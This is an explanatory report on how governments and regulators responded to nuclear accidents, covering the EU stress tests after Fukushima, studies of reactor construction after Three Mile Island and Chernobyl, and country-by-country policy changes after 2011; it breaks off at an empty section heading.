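The tests required operators to work out how far an earthquake, flood or storm could exceed the design level before safety systems failed. Operators also calculated how long they would have before the fuel overheated if they lost power and cooling, and described how staff could manage a severe accident once the fuel was melting. Throughout, engineers looked for "cliff edges", points where a slightly worse event causes a sudden loss of safety, such as when floodwater reaches the doorway of a generator room.

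On the second subject, operators had to assume that the power had already failed, whatever the cause, so they could not reply that a tsunami was impossible at their site. This made the tests well suited to finding general lessons, because it separated the ordinary problem of cooling a reactor without electricity from Fukushima's unusual tsunami.

ENSREG called a stress test a "targeted reassessment of the safety margins" and set no minimum number of hours or metres that a reactor had to reach. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that national regulators found no technical reason to shut any plant. The Commission had no power to overrule them. Their conclusion is not very informative by itself because the tests had no pass mark, so the lists of weaknesses are much more useful.

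The counts below come from EUbusiness. The last column sorts them roughly by what the weakness depends on.

| Missing safeguard | Reactors, out of 145 | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| More than an hour to restore safety functions after a blackout | 5 | Design |
| Passive protection against hydrogen explosions | 40 | Design |
| Earthquake estimate based on a 10,000-year period | 54 | Site and national method |
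| Flood estimate based on a 10,000-year period | 62 | Site and national method |
| Emergency procedures for all operating states, including shutdown | 57 | Common to all types |
| Severe accident guidelines for all operating states | 79 | Common to all types |
| Emergency equipment stored where a disaster cannot destroy it | 81 | Common to all types |
| Adequate instruments for measuring earthquakes on site | 121 | Common to all types |

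The Commission's report gives four reactors in the first row instead of five. It also counts only ten reactors with no earthquake instruments, so most of the 121 already had instruments but needed better ones.

### Weaknesses of particular designs

The designs differed most in how much time operators would have in a station blackout. ENSREG compared the time until core heat-up, when the fuel exceeds its safe temperature and the first damage may occur. Without countermeasures, this would take 30 to 40 minutes in some BWRs, one to four hours in a large PWR, about ten hours in a small PWR and more than ten in a British advanced gas-cooled reactor.

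The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) identifies these BWRs as Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden. All their core cooling pumps needed electricity, whereas Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima had steam-driven ones. In a total blackout, operators of the Nordic reactors would therefore have had far less time to restore cooling than those at Units 2 and 3, which both melted down. This weakness was specific to one BWR design, and a review limited to reactors of the Fukushima design would have missed it.

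PWRs had a weakness of their own during refuelling. If a PWR loses all power while it is open, a few days after shutdown, its fuel typically overheats within one to three hours. The time is shorter in "mid-loop operation", when workers drain the reactor to about the middle of its main coolant pipes. Safety studies had shown this before Fukushima. The owner of Temelín, a Czech plant with two VVERs, said it would stop using mid-loop operation in its regular outages.

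Protection against hydrogen also varied with the design. Most of Europe's older BWRs have nitrogen-filled containments, as the Fukushima reactors did. PWR owners mostly rely on recombiners, which use a catalyst to turn hydrogen and oxygen into water without power. But at several plants, including Temelín and Britain's Sizewell B, engineers had sized the recombiners for accidents less severe than a core melt.

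Some of the recommendations hardly apply to gas-cooled reactors. These reactors have no conventional containment, so their thick concrete pressure vessel is the last barrier. Plans for a severe accident therefore focus on keeping the vessel intact and repairing cracks. Romania's two CANDUs have so much water around the fuel that an accident would develop slowly, and a tank high in the building can feed the steam generators by gravity.

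### Weaknesses of particular sites

Every country concluded that a tsunami was either unrealistic at its plants or less severe than other floods it had already allowed for. Some sites still had limited protection against those other floods. Belgium's Tihange plant, on the river Meuse, could withstand a flood expected about once in 400 years, while most European plants used a once-in-10,000-years flood as their standard. Borssele in the Netherlands depended on public sea dykes, which the law required to withstand a once-in-4,000-years flood. Both plants had PWRs, but a BWR at either site would have had the same problem.

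French reactors account for most of the large flood and earthquake totals in the table. France based its flood estimates on a 1,000-year period plus a margin, because its regulator doubted that anyone could calculate a 10,000-year flood reliably. The 58 French reactors, three at Tihange and one at Borssele add up to the 62 in the table. For earthquakes, France had estimated probabilities at only three plants, each with two reactors. Its other 52 reactors and Romania's two add up to 54. These totals therefore reflect a disagreement about method between France and its neighbours, and do not mean that 62 reactors were badly protected from floods.

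Operators were much worse at estimating what would happen beyond the design level. ENSREG had told them to raise the assumed flood step by step until something failed, but only a few countries did so. Many replied that a larger flood was too unlikely to consider. ENSREG accepted this only for sites where the local geography practically rules out such a flood. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries claimed only in general terms that margins existed.

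### Weaknesses common to every type

Many of the remaining problems had little to do with the reactor itself. At most sites with several reactors, the original designers had not considered an accident at every reactor at once, and there was often only enough staff and spare equipment to handle an accident at one. Many severe accident guidelines were written only for a reactor at full power, and few covered the used fuel pools.

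Batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, although tests at some plants suggested they could last six to nine. Some plants kept fire engines and mobile pumps in buildings that could collapse in an earthquake. ENSREG also warned that electric turnstiles might lock during a blackout and keep staff from reaching valves they needed to open by hand.

Valves were also a problem. Engineers usually choose a "safe" position for a valve to take when it loses power, but that position may be wrong in a blackout, as it was for the isolation condenser at Fukushima's Unit 1. The same mistake is possible in a PWR, where a valve that closes to seal the containment can also cut off water to the steam generators.

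Fukushima therefore held lessons that applied across reactor designs, though several of them were not new. The Commission found that many plants had still not carried out measures that governments and regulators had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### Reasons to inspect and reasons to stop

A weakness found in all reactor types is a good reason to examine every reactor, because nobody can tell from the design alone which plants have it. Stopping a reactor is justified only if the weakness is serious enough, and the event that would expose it likely enough, that running the reactor until the repair is finished poses an unacceptable risk. An owner can add mobile generators and write the missing guidelines while the plant runs.

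The upgrades were also cheap compared with a long shutdown. Using estimates from the French regulator, the Commission expected them to cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion for all 132, an average of about €76 million to €190 million each. At an illustrative price of €50 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor running 85% of the time sells about €370 million of electricity a year, so the average cost would equal roughly two and a half to six months of sales.

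The strongest case for a pause concerned four BWRs in Finland and Sweden, where operators might have had barely half an hour to respond if the grid and every backup generator failed together. That estimate was deliberately cautious, and both countries kept the reactors running while their owners planned improvements.

The findings also do not match the earlier closures. Germany had already closed eight reactors, yet the reviewers commended it for filtered vents, recombiners and mobile pumps that its plants had had for years. If the common weaknesses had been serious enough to justify closing those eight, they would have justified closing most of the reactors in Europe.

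### The Greenpeace critique

Critics thought the tests were too narrow to support any reassurance. *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012), a study for Greenpeace from May 2012, covered 12 sites with 30 reactors, whose average age was 28 years. Wenisch and Becker objected that the tests took no account of ageing or design faults, and that operators did not have to consider aircraft crashes. The tests also assumed that every pipe, valve and pump was present and in good order.

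The Czech national report analysed a station blackout on the assumption that no earthquake, fire or flood had happened just before or after it, which rules out an accident like Fukushima. ENSREG described the report's time estimates as conservative because they assumed no help from repairs or mobile equipment. They were conservative in that respect but optimistic about the condition of the rest of the plant, so the real margin could be longer or shorter.

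Wenisch and Becker also complained that the reviewers had judged plants partly on improvements that owners had only promised, and that claims about earthquake margins rested mostly on engineering judgement. ENSREG largely concedes the second point in its report.

A month earlier, ENSREG and the European Commission had defended the exercise in *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), calling it a "rigorous review" of three main aspects of the accident. They argued that an aircraft crash endangers a reactor partly by cutting off power and cooling, which the tests did examine. That argument does not address whether the building would survive the impact. ENSREG also acknowledged that the tests could not replace the more detailed work of national regulators, who review each plant about every ten years.

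Events in Belgium soon supported the critics of the stress tests' scope. In the summer of 2012, inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel at Doel 3, a PWR, and then similar flaws at Tihange 2. The flaws in both vessels probably formed when the steel was forged, and the stress tests had no means of finding them. Both reactors stayed shut until mid-2013. In October 2012 the Commission cited Doel 3 as a reason to continue checks with modern techniques, and asked regulators to pay more attention to ageing.

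### What became of the recommendations

Governments drew up national action plans, and regulators reviewed one another's progress in 2013 and 2015. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements in place by 2015. Mobile pumps and generators arrived quickly, but larger projects such as France's hard core took much longer.

The Commission also wanted stronger EU law, because the existing nuclear safety directive contained only general principles. EU governments adopted a revised directive in July 2014. It sets the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding releases that are very large or come too early for the authorities to protect people. New plants must meet this objective in full, while owners of older plants must make any reasonably practicable improvements. The directive also strengthens the independence of regulators and requires a safety review of each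 plant at least every ten years.

EU regulators must now review one another's nuclear plants every six years, each time on a chosen subject. They began with ageing in 2017, five years after Wenisch and Becker had criticised the EU stress tests for omitting it, and moved on to fire protection in 2023. The directive requiring these reviews still sets no common threshold that plants must meet, and the European Commission still cannot close a reactor.

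Sweden required more than the directive did. In 2014 its regulator ruled that any reactor running after 2020 must have a separate core cooling system that works without the plant's normal power supply. Forsmark's owner installed one at each of its three reactors. In 2015 the owners of Ringhals and Oskarshamn decided to close four older reactors, three BWRs and a PWR, before the requirement took effect. They mainly blamed low electricity prices and a tax on nuclear capacity, but the cost of the new system made it even harder to keep the reactors running.

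## Studies of reactor building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The earlier accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) also led to restrictions on reactors that had not failed. Economists have studied reactor building over the decades since, and they disagree about which accident did more to stop it.

### What failed in 1979 and 1986

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a PWR barely a year old. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) describes how it failed. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left a valve closed, and no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Nothing on the control panel showed this, so the operators turned off pumps that the core needed.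 About half the core melted. The steel vessel held, and little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of the same make in Ohio, but the warning never reached other plants.

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK. On 26 April 1986 its operators were testing whether the turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power dropped too low, so they pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it and bypassed the automatic shutdown signals. Then the cooling water began to boil. Boiling strengthens the chain reaction in an RBMK, because graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them. In a PWR or BWR the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. At Unit 4 the power surged, explosions destroyed the reactor, and the graphite burned for about ten days.

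Confusing instruments and lost warnings can trouble any plant. Chernobyl's main physical flaw was much more specific, and no Western country had an RBMK.

### Seven reactors of the same make

The American company Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) designed the reactor at Three Mile Island. In April 1979, the Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Sees Need For* reported that the United States had 72 licensed nuclear plants, 43 of them PWRs, including nine by B&W. An NRC spokesman said then that the agency was not considering any shutdowns.

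Four days after the Three Mile Island accident, NRC staff warned in a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), that parts of the accident might apply to reactors in general as well as to those built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). On 25 April, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, urged the commissioners to shut every B&W plant. According to Time's *Nixing Nukes*, other critics wanted all American reactors closed.

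Between 7 and 17 May the NRC ordered the plants similar to Three Mile Island to shut down, or stay shut, until their owners had made immediate improvements. The orders affected seven operating units, according to an NRC letter to Congress (1979), and the last received clearance to restart on 6 July. In its order for Crystal River 3, a B&W plant in Florida, the NRC explained that these reactors seemed unusually sensitive to disturbances in the circuit that feeds the steam generators.

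After Three Mile Island, design diversity worked much as its advocates would hope. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued an order for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but not for the 34 pressurized water reactors by other makers or for boiling water reactors. It helped that the NRC could identify a feature of the Babcock & Wilcox design and that the fixes took only weeks.

The NRC kept the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island shut until after a public hearing, and it restarted only in 1985, according to Physics Today. The other Babcock & Wilcox reactors were running again within about two months, so the design can hardly explain Unit 1's six-year wait.

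Three Mile Island's effect on licensing was much less selective. President Carter's commission of inquiry called for a pause in new operating licences, and in 1980 the NRC adopted an action plan of changes for the whole industry. The changes also affected BWRs such as Shoreham, a Long Island plant that never sold electricity commercially. After the accident the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and the county and state refused to take part in one for Shoreham. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Decommissioning Status for Shutdown US Plants* dates Shoreham's licence to 21 April 1989 and its closure to 28 June.

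### Referendums in Sweden and Italy

Sweden voted on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually phase it out, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarises, thinks Sweden would not have held the referendum without the accident, but he attributes it mainly to the parties' short-term interests. The government meanwhile let owners load fuel into new reactors and finish others. At the end of 2010 Sweden still had ten reactors running, most of them BWRs.

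In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on the rules and payments for siting nuclear plants. Politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power itself, and Italy gave up all four of its plants: one gas-cooled reactor, one PWR and two BWRs, one of which had stopped operating years earlier. Voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011.

After Chernobyl, whether voters could object to nuclear power mattered more than whether a country's reactors shared the failed reactor's design. The Soviet Union modified its remaining reactors of that design, the RBMK, and kept them running. These included the three undamaged ones at Chernobyl, the last of which closed in 2000. Eleven RBMKs were still operating elsewhere 25 years after the accident.

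### Counting construction starts

Individual countries cannot show whether an accident changed building worldwide. Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, approached that question with data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The 2013 working paper sets out the method in full. Its main equation is

log S(i,t) = β₀ + β₁ log S(i,t−1) + β₂ log E(i,t−1) + β₃ LUC + β₄ TMI + β₅ CHER + μ(i)

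Here S is the capacity, in megawatts, of the reactors that country i began building in year t, and E is the country's energy consumption. Each of the three accident variables equals 1 in the years when that accident is assumed to have an effect and 0 otherwise. LUC stands for Lucens, a small Swiss reactor that failed in 1969. The last term, μ, accounts for permanent differences between countries.

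Because nobody knows in advance how long an accident's effect lasts, Csereklyei ran a regression for every combination of end years (41 × 31 × 24 = 30,504 for each country) and kept the one that fitted best. Combining the countries gave a coefficient of −0.02 for Three Mile Island, which was far from statistically significant, and −0.82 for Chernobyl, which was highly significant. Allowing for a general downward trend over time weakened the Chernobyl coefficient to −0.54.

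Since the scale is logarithmic, −0.82 means a fall of about 56%, and −0.54 a fall of about 42%. (Csereklyei reads the first as 82% more construction had there been no accident, but the correct figure is about 127%.) These percentages deserve little trust, however. A typical country began no reactors in a typical year, and since zero has no logarithm, Csereklyei added one megawatt to every observation. On that scale, going from no reactor to one of 1,000 megawatts adds 6.9, while going from one to two adds only 0.7, so the coefficient mostly reflects whether countries built anything.

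The search for end years is a bigger problem, because picking the period that fits best and then testing it on the same data makes effects look more certain than they are. It also produces odd results. For the Czech Republic, the best-fitting "effect" of Three Mile Island is a building boom that lasted only for 1979. Csereklyei calls some of the country results highly questionable and advises caution with them.

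The direction of the Chernobyl result is more credible than its size. A simpler version of the model, without accident variables, shows reactor building below its long-run level from 1986 onwards, after allowing for energy demand. It also shows building weakening as early as 1976 or 1977, before either accident.

### Counting reactors in operation

The preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) measures the yearly change in the number of reactors in operation in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. It compares the years before Chernobyl with the years after it. It classes 15 of the countries as democracies, based on an index of political systems in 1985.

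| Change in yearly reactor growth per country | No controls | Allowing for income | Allowing for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.28 | −0.30 |

They multiply the first figure by 34 countries and 38 years to estimate that the world would have built 389 more reactors without Chernobyl, almost as many as it now has. The estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier average for four decades.

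Makarin and colleagues conclude that democracies drove the decline. The first column supports this, but in the other two, growth also fell significantly outside the democracies. Democracies also had far more reactors to begin with, 294 of the world's 363 in 1985, or about 20 per country compared with fewer than four elsewhere. Relative to fleet size, the fall in the last two columns was, if anything, larger outside the democracies.

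Timing is a more serious problem. The graphs show growth dropping abruptly in 1986, but even the fastest American plants begun around 1970 took five years to build, so a decision in 1986 not to start a reactor could hardly reduce the number in operation before the 1990s. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier abstract (Qian, 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies, which could slow growth sooner. But construction starts had been falling since 1977, and the number of new reactors coming into service would have dropped in the mid-1980s even without Chernobyl.

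### Whether Chernobyl's effect fades

Makarin and colleagues call the decline in reactor building permanent, but Csereklyei finds that it ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005. In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, it lasted until the data ended in 2009. Csereklyei finds no negative effect in Japan.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Makarin and colleagues use one variable for all the years after 1986, so their estimate is an average over those years and cannot show a recovery. They find smaller declines in the countries they class as non-democracies, which include China and South Korea. Together, the results suggest that reactor building recovered in parts of Asia but stayed low in much of the West.

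Chernobyl didn't cause all of that slump. By the mid-1980s France already got 65% to 70% of its electricity from reactors and sometimes had to run them below capacity, so it had little reason to begin more. Fallout doesn't explain the pattern well, since Csereklyei found no clear link between how long the effect lasted in a country and how far its capital was from the accident. The Kennan Institute suggests that countries nearer Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine still gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power.

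### Donations, advertisements and miners

Makarin and colleagues think that fossil fuel interests turned fear of Chernobyl into policy. Lobbying could easily spread an accident's effects to other reactor designs, because a coal company gains as much from blocking a PWR as from blocking an RBMK.

One study compared political donations by 381 US fossil fuel firms with those of other companies from 1979 to 2014. The fossil fuel firms gave about 40% more than the others in the 1986 election cycle and 49% more over the following decade, though both increases are only weakly significant. The gap then closed, but it reached about 145% in the two cycles after Fukushima.

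The researchers also matched donations with more than 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills. Before Chernobyl, a member who received more fossil fuel money than usual was, if anything, less likely than usual to vote against nuclear power. After Chernobyl, such a member was more likely than usual to do so, especially when the vote was close.

After the accident, newspapers that already depended on fossil fuel advertising became more hostile to nuclear power, even though fossil fuel firms did not buy more newspaper advertising. The study used ChatGPT to classify articles from the three largest dailies in each state. A newspaper with twice the share of fossil fuel advertising later published roughly 17% more anti-nuclear articles. This suggests that editors or owners were protecting their income without anyone asking them to.

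In Britain, the miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. Chernobyl came a year after the miners had lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. After the accident, each sponsored member made about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other members. They did not talk more about hospitals or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase in anti-nuclear speeches. This is the most convincing of the three results, because it largely rules out a general concern for public safety as the explanation.

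The evidence on sponsored members of parliament is the least directly connected to reactor building, since those members were all in opposition and parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters. The American evidence is weak for a different reason, which is that oil prices collapsed in 1986, so fossil fuel firms had other reasons to seek support in Congress that year. The largest increase in donations also followed Fukushima, when the United States kept its reactors running.

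Qian reports that the slowdown was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves than in other democracies, as the lobbying theory predicts. But countries with plenty of coal and gas also have less need for reactors, and Csereklyei found that dependence on imported energy encourages building. That would produce the same pattern without lobbying. Local opponents may have mattered as well. According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), American states with greener politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Lobbying probably helped spread Chernobyl's effects, though nobody has shown how many reactors it prevented.

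### Which accident ended American construction

Csereklyei finds that Three Mile Island had a huge effect in the United States, equivalent to a drop from about two large reactors a year to none, and that Chernobyl had no effect there. By contrast, Makarin and colleagues find that the American fleet kept growing steeply after Three Mile Island in 1979 and stopped growing after Chernobyl in 1986. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), takes this to mean that Chernobyl ended American construction and that Three Mile Island had surprisingly little effect.

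Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, doubt that accidents explain the decline in reactor building. They found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Their longer account, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), gives the reasons. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% after the oil crises. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which added heavily to the cost of plants that take many years to build. Utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

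Sixty percent of the cancellations came after the Three Mile Island accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Giving up a half-built reactor costs much more than cancelling a plan, so these abandonments are better evidence of an effect than the cancellations. But excess capacity and record interest rates in those years could also have led utilities to abandon reactors.

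Poberejsky and Gex estimated that without the Three Mile Island accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the American record before 1979. Their estimate is probably far too high. The size of a fleet reflects orders placed many years before, so the estimate also includes reactors lost because orders collapsed between 1974 and 1978.

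The studies reach different conclusions largely because they cover different stages of the same decline. American utilities stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, abandoned most of the half-built ones after it, and were still bringing the rest into service when Chernobyl exploded. With no new orders, the fleet would have stopped growing around then even without the Chernobyl accident, which is therefore the least likely explanation for the end of American reactor building. Three Mile Island worsened the decline and may have prevented an early recovery.

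### Why construction says little about shutdowns

Csereklyei considered studying shutdowns too, but decided against it on the grounds that no country had immediately shut running plants after either accident. However, the seven B&W reactors were out of service for weeks under the NRC's orders of May 1979. Those shutdowns don't affect data on construction starts, because work on the reactors had begun years before. The closures in Italy don't appear in such data either.

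A government can also decide against a new reactor much more easily than it can shut down a running one, because a shutdown removes electricity that people are using, from a plant that someone has already paid for. When a reactor has not been built, the government may have a decade to find an alternative.

A country that stops building reactors may become less willing to shut the ones it has. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Owners had few new plants to replace their old ones, so they kept the old ones running past their planned retirement dates.

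The number of reactors in operation falls when one closes permanently, but not if another opens in the same year. It can also miss long stoppages. For years after 2011, the IAEA's statistics listed most of Japan's idle reactors as operational.

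## Comparisons of national decisions after Fukushima

Researchers who study Fukushima's effects across countries mostly compare government decisions rather than reactor numbers. Thirty countries and territories had operating power reactors at the end of 2010. The fullest account of their responses is *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The table draws mainly on that report and runs to the end of 2017.

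| Place | Reactors, end of 2010 | Policy before the accident | Kind of response | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 BWRs, 24 PWRs | Raise nuclear power to about 50% of electricity by 2030 | Reactors stopped | All idle in May 2012, five restarted under new standards by 2017; goal cut to 20–22% |
| Germany | 11 PWRs, 6 BWRs | Phase-out, delayed in December 2010 | Reactors stopped, closure dates set | Eight closed in 2011, the rest due to close by 2022 |
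| Switzerland | 3 PWRs, 2 BWRs | Replace old reactors with new ones | Closure dates proposed, building plans dropped | New reactors banned by a 2017 vote, no closing dates for old ones |
| Taiwan | 4 BWRs, 2 PWRs | Finish two more BWRs, perhaps build six other reactors | Closure dates set, building stopped | All six to close by 2025, both new BWRs halted |
| Belgium | 7 PWRs | Phase-out law of 2003, extension promised for three reactors | Closure dates kept at first | Extension shelved in 2011, granted by 2015 |
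| Italy | None | Return to nuclear power with PWRs | Building plans dropped | Referendum in June 2011 |
| China | 11 PWRs, 2 heavy-water | Rapid expansion | Building approvals paused | Approvals resumed in late 2012, with a lower target |
| South Korea | 17 PWRs, 4 heavy-water | Expansion | Reviewed only until 2017 | New president then announced a phase-out |
| France | 58 PWRs | Keep the fleet | Reviewed only at first | Law of 2015 capped total capacity |
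| United States | 69 PWRs, 35 BWRs | Encourage new reactors | Reviewed only | Upgrades ordered |
| Sweden | 7 BWRs, 3 PWRs | Allow replacement reactors, from 2010 | Reviewed only | Government kept the 2010 law |
| Mexico | 2 BWRs | Possible expansion | Reviewed only | Expansion dropped after gas discoveries |
| Canada | 18 heavy-water | Refurbish old reactors | Reviewed only | Upgrades ordered |
| India | 17 heavy-water, 2 BWRs | Rapid expansion | Reviewed only | Protests delayed a new PWR |
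| Belarus | None | Build a first plant | Unchanged | Agreed in October 2011 to buy two Russian PWRs |

### Switzerland, Italy and Belgium

Swiss utilities had applied in 2008 to build three replacement reactors, and in February 2011 voters in the canton of Bern narrowly backed one of them. Three days after the earthquake, the government suspended all three applications. In May the cabinet proposed to build no more reactors and to close the existing five after 50 years of operation, between 2019 and 2034.

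The Swiss regulator concluded that Switzerland's five reactors could stay in service, and the two chambers of parliament disagreed about whether to limit their operating lives. In November 2016 voters rejected a faster phase-out. In May 2017 they approved a law that bans new reactors but lets existing ones run for as long as the regulator considers them safe. By then the accident had ended Swiss plans for new reactors but had not closed any existing ones.

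Italy had no operating reactors, but Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to start building PWRs by 2013. After the accident, it suspended the plan for at least a year. In June 2011, about 94% of those who voted in a referendum opposed a return to nuclear power. The same ballot asked whether ministers should be able to avoid trial while in office, so some voters were probably also punishing Berlusconi. Jeremy Gordon, a communication consultant in the energy industry, visited Milan shortly before the vote and heard that Italians trusted their engineers but doubted the integrity of whoever would oversee the plants.

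Belgium's 2003 law limited each of its seven PWRs to 40 years. In 2009 the government promised the three oldest another ten years, but it never changed the law, and it shelved the promise after Fukushima. In July 2012, with the electricity supply beginning to look insecure, the government gave Tihange 1 its ten extra years. Between 2012 and 2014, unexpected stoppages, including those at the two reactors with flawed vessels, put more than half of Belgium's nuclear capacity out of service, so the government offered Doel 1 and 2 ten more years as well. They received approval to restart in late 2015. The Nuclear Energy Agency counts Belgium among the countries that changed policy because of the accident, but by late 2015 all three reactors had the extension promised in 2009.

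### Taiwan, South Korea and China

Taiwan's state utility was finishing two advanced BWRs at Lungmen despite years of opposition. A 2002 law had made a nuclear-free Taiwan an official aim, but in 2009 the utility was still considering six more reactors. In November 2011 the government announced that the six operating reactors would close when they reached 40 years, between 2018 and 2025. The regulator had found no safety concerns at any of them, and a European review in 2013 also found none.

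Large protests continued, and in 2014 the government halted Lungmen. Unit 1 passed checks on 126 systems before its owner sealed it in July 2015. The government proposed a referendum on the plant, but the result would count only if half of all eligible voters took part, and all six earlier referendums, on other subjects, had missed that threshold. The dispute over this rule was still unresolved when the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposed nuclear power, won the January 2016 election. A year later parliament wrote the 2025 end date into law.

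South Korea inspected its reactors in 2011, found no problems and kept its plan to expand. It also began about $1 billion of upgrades. Public trust fell further in 2012 and 2013, when it emerged that staff at the Kori 1 reactor had concealed a station blackout and that suppliers had forged safety documents. The government lowered its target for nuclear power's share of generating capacity from about 40% to 29%, but did not cancel any planned reactors.

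By 2017 opposition to nuclear power had become mainstream in South Korea. Gordon reports that all seven candidates in that year's presidential election supported a phase-out, and attributes part of the shift to *Pandora*, a 2016 film about a nuclear accident after an earthquake. The winner, Moon Jae-in, announced a phase-out in June. It is hard to say how much Fukushima contributed, since the domestic scandals alone might have led to the same decision.

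China stopped approving new reactors within days of the accident and suspended earlier approvals for as many as 25. Inspectors finished checking its existing plants by June 2011, and none had to shut. Construction already under way continued. When approvals resumed in late 2012, the government accepted only newer designs and temporarily excluded inland sites. The new requirements could add 10–20% to the cost of each unit. China also reduced its 2020 target for nuclear capacity from 80 gigawatts to 58. Even so, its nuclear capacity more than doubled between 2012 and 2015. The pause was short, but most of the projects it affected were PWRs, a different type from the reactors at Fukushima.

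### Did resemblance to Fukushima matter?

At first sight, places with BWRs seem more likely to have responded strongly. In 2011 the governments of Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Taiwan and Belgium announced that they would close existing reactors early or hold them to a fixed limit. All but Belgium had BWRs. These five included four of the ten places that ran BWRs and one of the 20 that did not. If the five had been drawn at random from the 30, four or more would have had BWRs only about 3% of the time.

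But the accident happened in Japan, so Japan's response is weak evidence of how reactor design affects one country's reaction to an accident in another. Without Japan, the figures are three of nine and one of 20, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Counting South Korea's later turn against nuclear power would weaken the link further.

Decisions about particular reactors are a better test. Taiwan and Switzerland applied age limits to PWRs and BWRs alike, much as Germany did. Five places had reactors with the Mark I containment: Japan, the United States, Taiwan, Switzerland and Spain. Spain's, Garoña, was very similar to Fukushima's Unit 1. A previous government had ordered it to close in 2013, but in 2012, a year after the accident, a new government offered to let it run until 2019. Its owner shut it in December 2012 anyway, to avoid a tax.

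Mühleberg, the Swiss reactor with a Mark I containment, is a possible exception. In 2013 its owner decided to close it in 2019, and it closed before an older PWR at Beznau. The owner blamed political and regulatory uncertainty, and upgrades are also expensive for a small reactor that is the only one on its site. Resemblance to the Fukushima reactors may have added to the pressure on some governments, but it seldom determined which reactors they closed.

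### How much lasting change

The Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that outside Japan there was "little ultimate change" in energy policy directly attributable to the accident. Countries committed to nuclear power stayed committed, and those planning to give it up did so sooner. The executive summary of its report also makes exceptions for Taiwan and some countries in Western Europe.

The agency reviewed news reports, press releases and material from governments, and compared forecasts that it publishes jointly with the IAEA. In 2009 the two bodies expected the world to have between 511 and 782 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2035. By 2016 they expected between 418 and 683 gigawatts, a drop of 18% in the lower forecast and 13% in the higher one.

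Several things besides Fukushima could explain the fall, including the financial crisis and cheap American gas. Mexico gave up its nuclear expansion after finding gas, and Vietnam cancelled its first reactors in 2016 because coal had become cheaper and demand was growing more slowly than expected. But Kuwait dropped plans for four reactors because of the accident, and Thailand twice postponed its first reactor.

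Fukushima's share of the fall in construction starts is hard to separate from that of other causes, but it was not necessarily small. The agency describes the 33 construction starts in the six years after the accident as significant progress. That is five or six a year, compared with 16 in 2010, most of them in China. Although 2010 was a peak, China paused approvals as a direct result of the accident, and that pause must account for part of the drop.

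The agency also has an interest in the answer, since its mission is to help its members maintain and develop nuclear energy, and staff in its nuclear development division wrote the account. The IAEA, its partner in the forecasts, has a similar duty to promote nuclear power. This gives little reason to doubt the dates and decisions, which others can check, but more reason to question the judgement that the accident changed so little. *The Fukushima Disaster Didn't Scare the World Off Nuclear Power*, a 2021 article by Maizland for the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats that judgement but relies on the agency's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

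### Comparing groups of countries

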